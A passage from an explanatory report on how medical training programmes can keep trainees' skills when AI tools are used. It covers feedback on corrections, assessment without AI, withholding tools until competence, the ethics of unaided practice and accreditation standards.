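Software can compare the trainee's version with the final one and show the trainee what changed, as it does in the radiology department in Basel. But most of the changes there were small, and a resident who gets dozens of notices about missing words may stop reading them. A programme could send every change automatically but ask the supervisor to explain only changes to a finding, a diagnosis or a treatment.

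The time needed to explain each disagreement in writing seems manageable. In the Nottingham study, consultants disagreed with 144 overnight reports in three weeks. Writing a two-minute explanation for each would have taken just under five hours in total, or an average of six minutes for each of the 48 consultants.

When supervisors return corrections to trainees, explaining them matters more than pointing out the errors. Teachers in the course that Banerjee and colleagues studied explained the reasoning behind their corrections to AI-written cases. No experiment in this literature has shown that returning corrections stops trainees from repeating an AI's mistake, and it does nothing about errors that the supervisor misses.

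### Regular assessment without AI

Assessment without AI shows whether an error has reached the fourth step and whether a trainee has developed a skill at all. BMJ Group reports that the 2025 editorial recommends supervised stations or in-person examinations that exclude AI, especially for physical examination, bedside communication, teamwork and professional judgment. For other work, the editorial recommends that teachers assume students used AI and grade the process as well as the result.

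In the opinion piece *Neverskilling*, Grover argues that entrustment decisions should consider a trainee's work without AI, her work with it and her ability to supervise it. A colonoscopy trainee might have to inspect the bowel adequately in a few procedures without AI, then use the AI without acting on its false alarms, and explain how it could fail.

An ordinary examination could miss bias transmission, because the errors appear mainly on the kind of case that the AI got wrong, as they did in Vicente and colleagues' experiment. An assessment therefore has to include cases that the trainee's own tools are known to get wrong.

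A test of residents' skill has to include enough cases. If a resident would get 80% of cases right in the long run, her score on a 20-case test will typically vary by about nine percentage points either way by chance. To tell a small loss of skill from bad luck, a programme would need many more cases or results from several tests.

Having trainees work on real patients without AI raises an ethical objection, because it may deny those patients a benefit. In the colonoscopy trial described earlier, doctors found adenomas in about 14 more of every 100 patients when they used AI. If the same gap applied to a trainee's unassisted procedures, those 14 patients would leave with an undetected adenoma.

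Programmes can often have trainees work unaided without depriving patients of the software's help. A radiology resident can record her reading of a scan and then turn on the software before anyone acts on the report. Trainees can also practise on simulations and recorded procedures, where no patient can be harmed. In a live colonoscopy, the supervisor could perhaps watch a second screen with the software on while the trainee works from one without it. Where none of this is possible, the programme has to weigh real harm to today's patients against the uncertain benefit of a more capable doctor later.

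### Withholding a tool until a trainee has the skill

The strictest measure is to give trainees a tool only after they have shown they can do the task without it. This mainly addresses never-skilling, but trainees who already have the skill should also be better at rejecting wrong outputs.

Grover suggests that trainees start without AI, preferably in simulation, and later alternate between sessions with and without it. *From authoring to editing* similarly proposes that trainees learn to write notes before editing an AI's drafts. Neither gives a tested threshold for making this change, and *From authoring to editing* treats the timing as an open question. An entrustment decision could settle the timing for each trainee, as it does for other kinds of independence.

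A rule that delays trainees' use of AI scribes takes away time they could spend with patients or asleep. *From authoring to editing* cites an evaluation at five academic health centres in which residents who adopted scribes spent 94 minutes less on electronic records for every eight scheduled hours, compared with an average saving of 13 minutes among all clinicians who adopted them. Residents can also easily evade the rule by using a chatbot on their phones, which the hospital cannot withhold.

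Some skills may no longer be worth the effort of training. Grover's example is calculating complex chemotherapy doses, which electronic systems now do. He thinks most educators would accept that doctors can't do it by hand, as long as the systems are reliable and audited. He would keep a minimum level of unaided skill in finding growths during colonoscopy, because the software may be unavailable or the case may be unlike those it was trained on. He considers clinical reasoning much harder to hand over, since doctors need their own understanding of a disease to notice when a system's suggestion doesn't fit.

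This division of skills is sensible, although people will disagree about where some of them belong. A programme can ask how often trainees will have to work without the tool, how much harm its failures could do and whether anyone without the skill could notice those failures. Recognising stasis dermatitis clearly passes this test, because the resident needed it on a night shift without the LLM and would have needed it to see that the LLM was wrong.

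### What accreditors require

Accreditation rules could require a programme to act even if its staff would prefer not to. *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* connects AI to Standard 6.3 of the Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits American medical schools. The standard, which isn't specific to AI, concerns preparing students for lifelong self-directed learning. A school whose students get direct answers from a chatbot may find it harder to show that they can learn independently.

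UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *Questions on AI in education* lists the second version of the Association of American Medical Colleges' principles for responsible AI use in medical education, published in 2025. These principles are guidance, not conditions of accreditation. Rules differ by country and profession and can change quickly, so a programme should check its own accreditor's current standards.

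Programmes can also build AI safeguards into existing requirements. *From authoring to editing* describes a pilot in which 48 internal medicine residents produced nearly 1,000 notes with an AI scribe over six months. The team that ran it proposed seven safeguards and matched them to the core competencies of the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education, which accredits American residency programmes.
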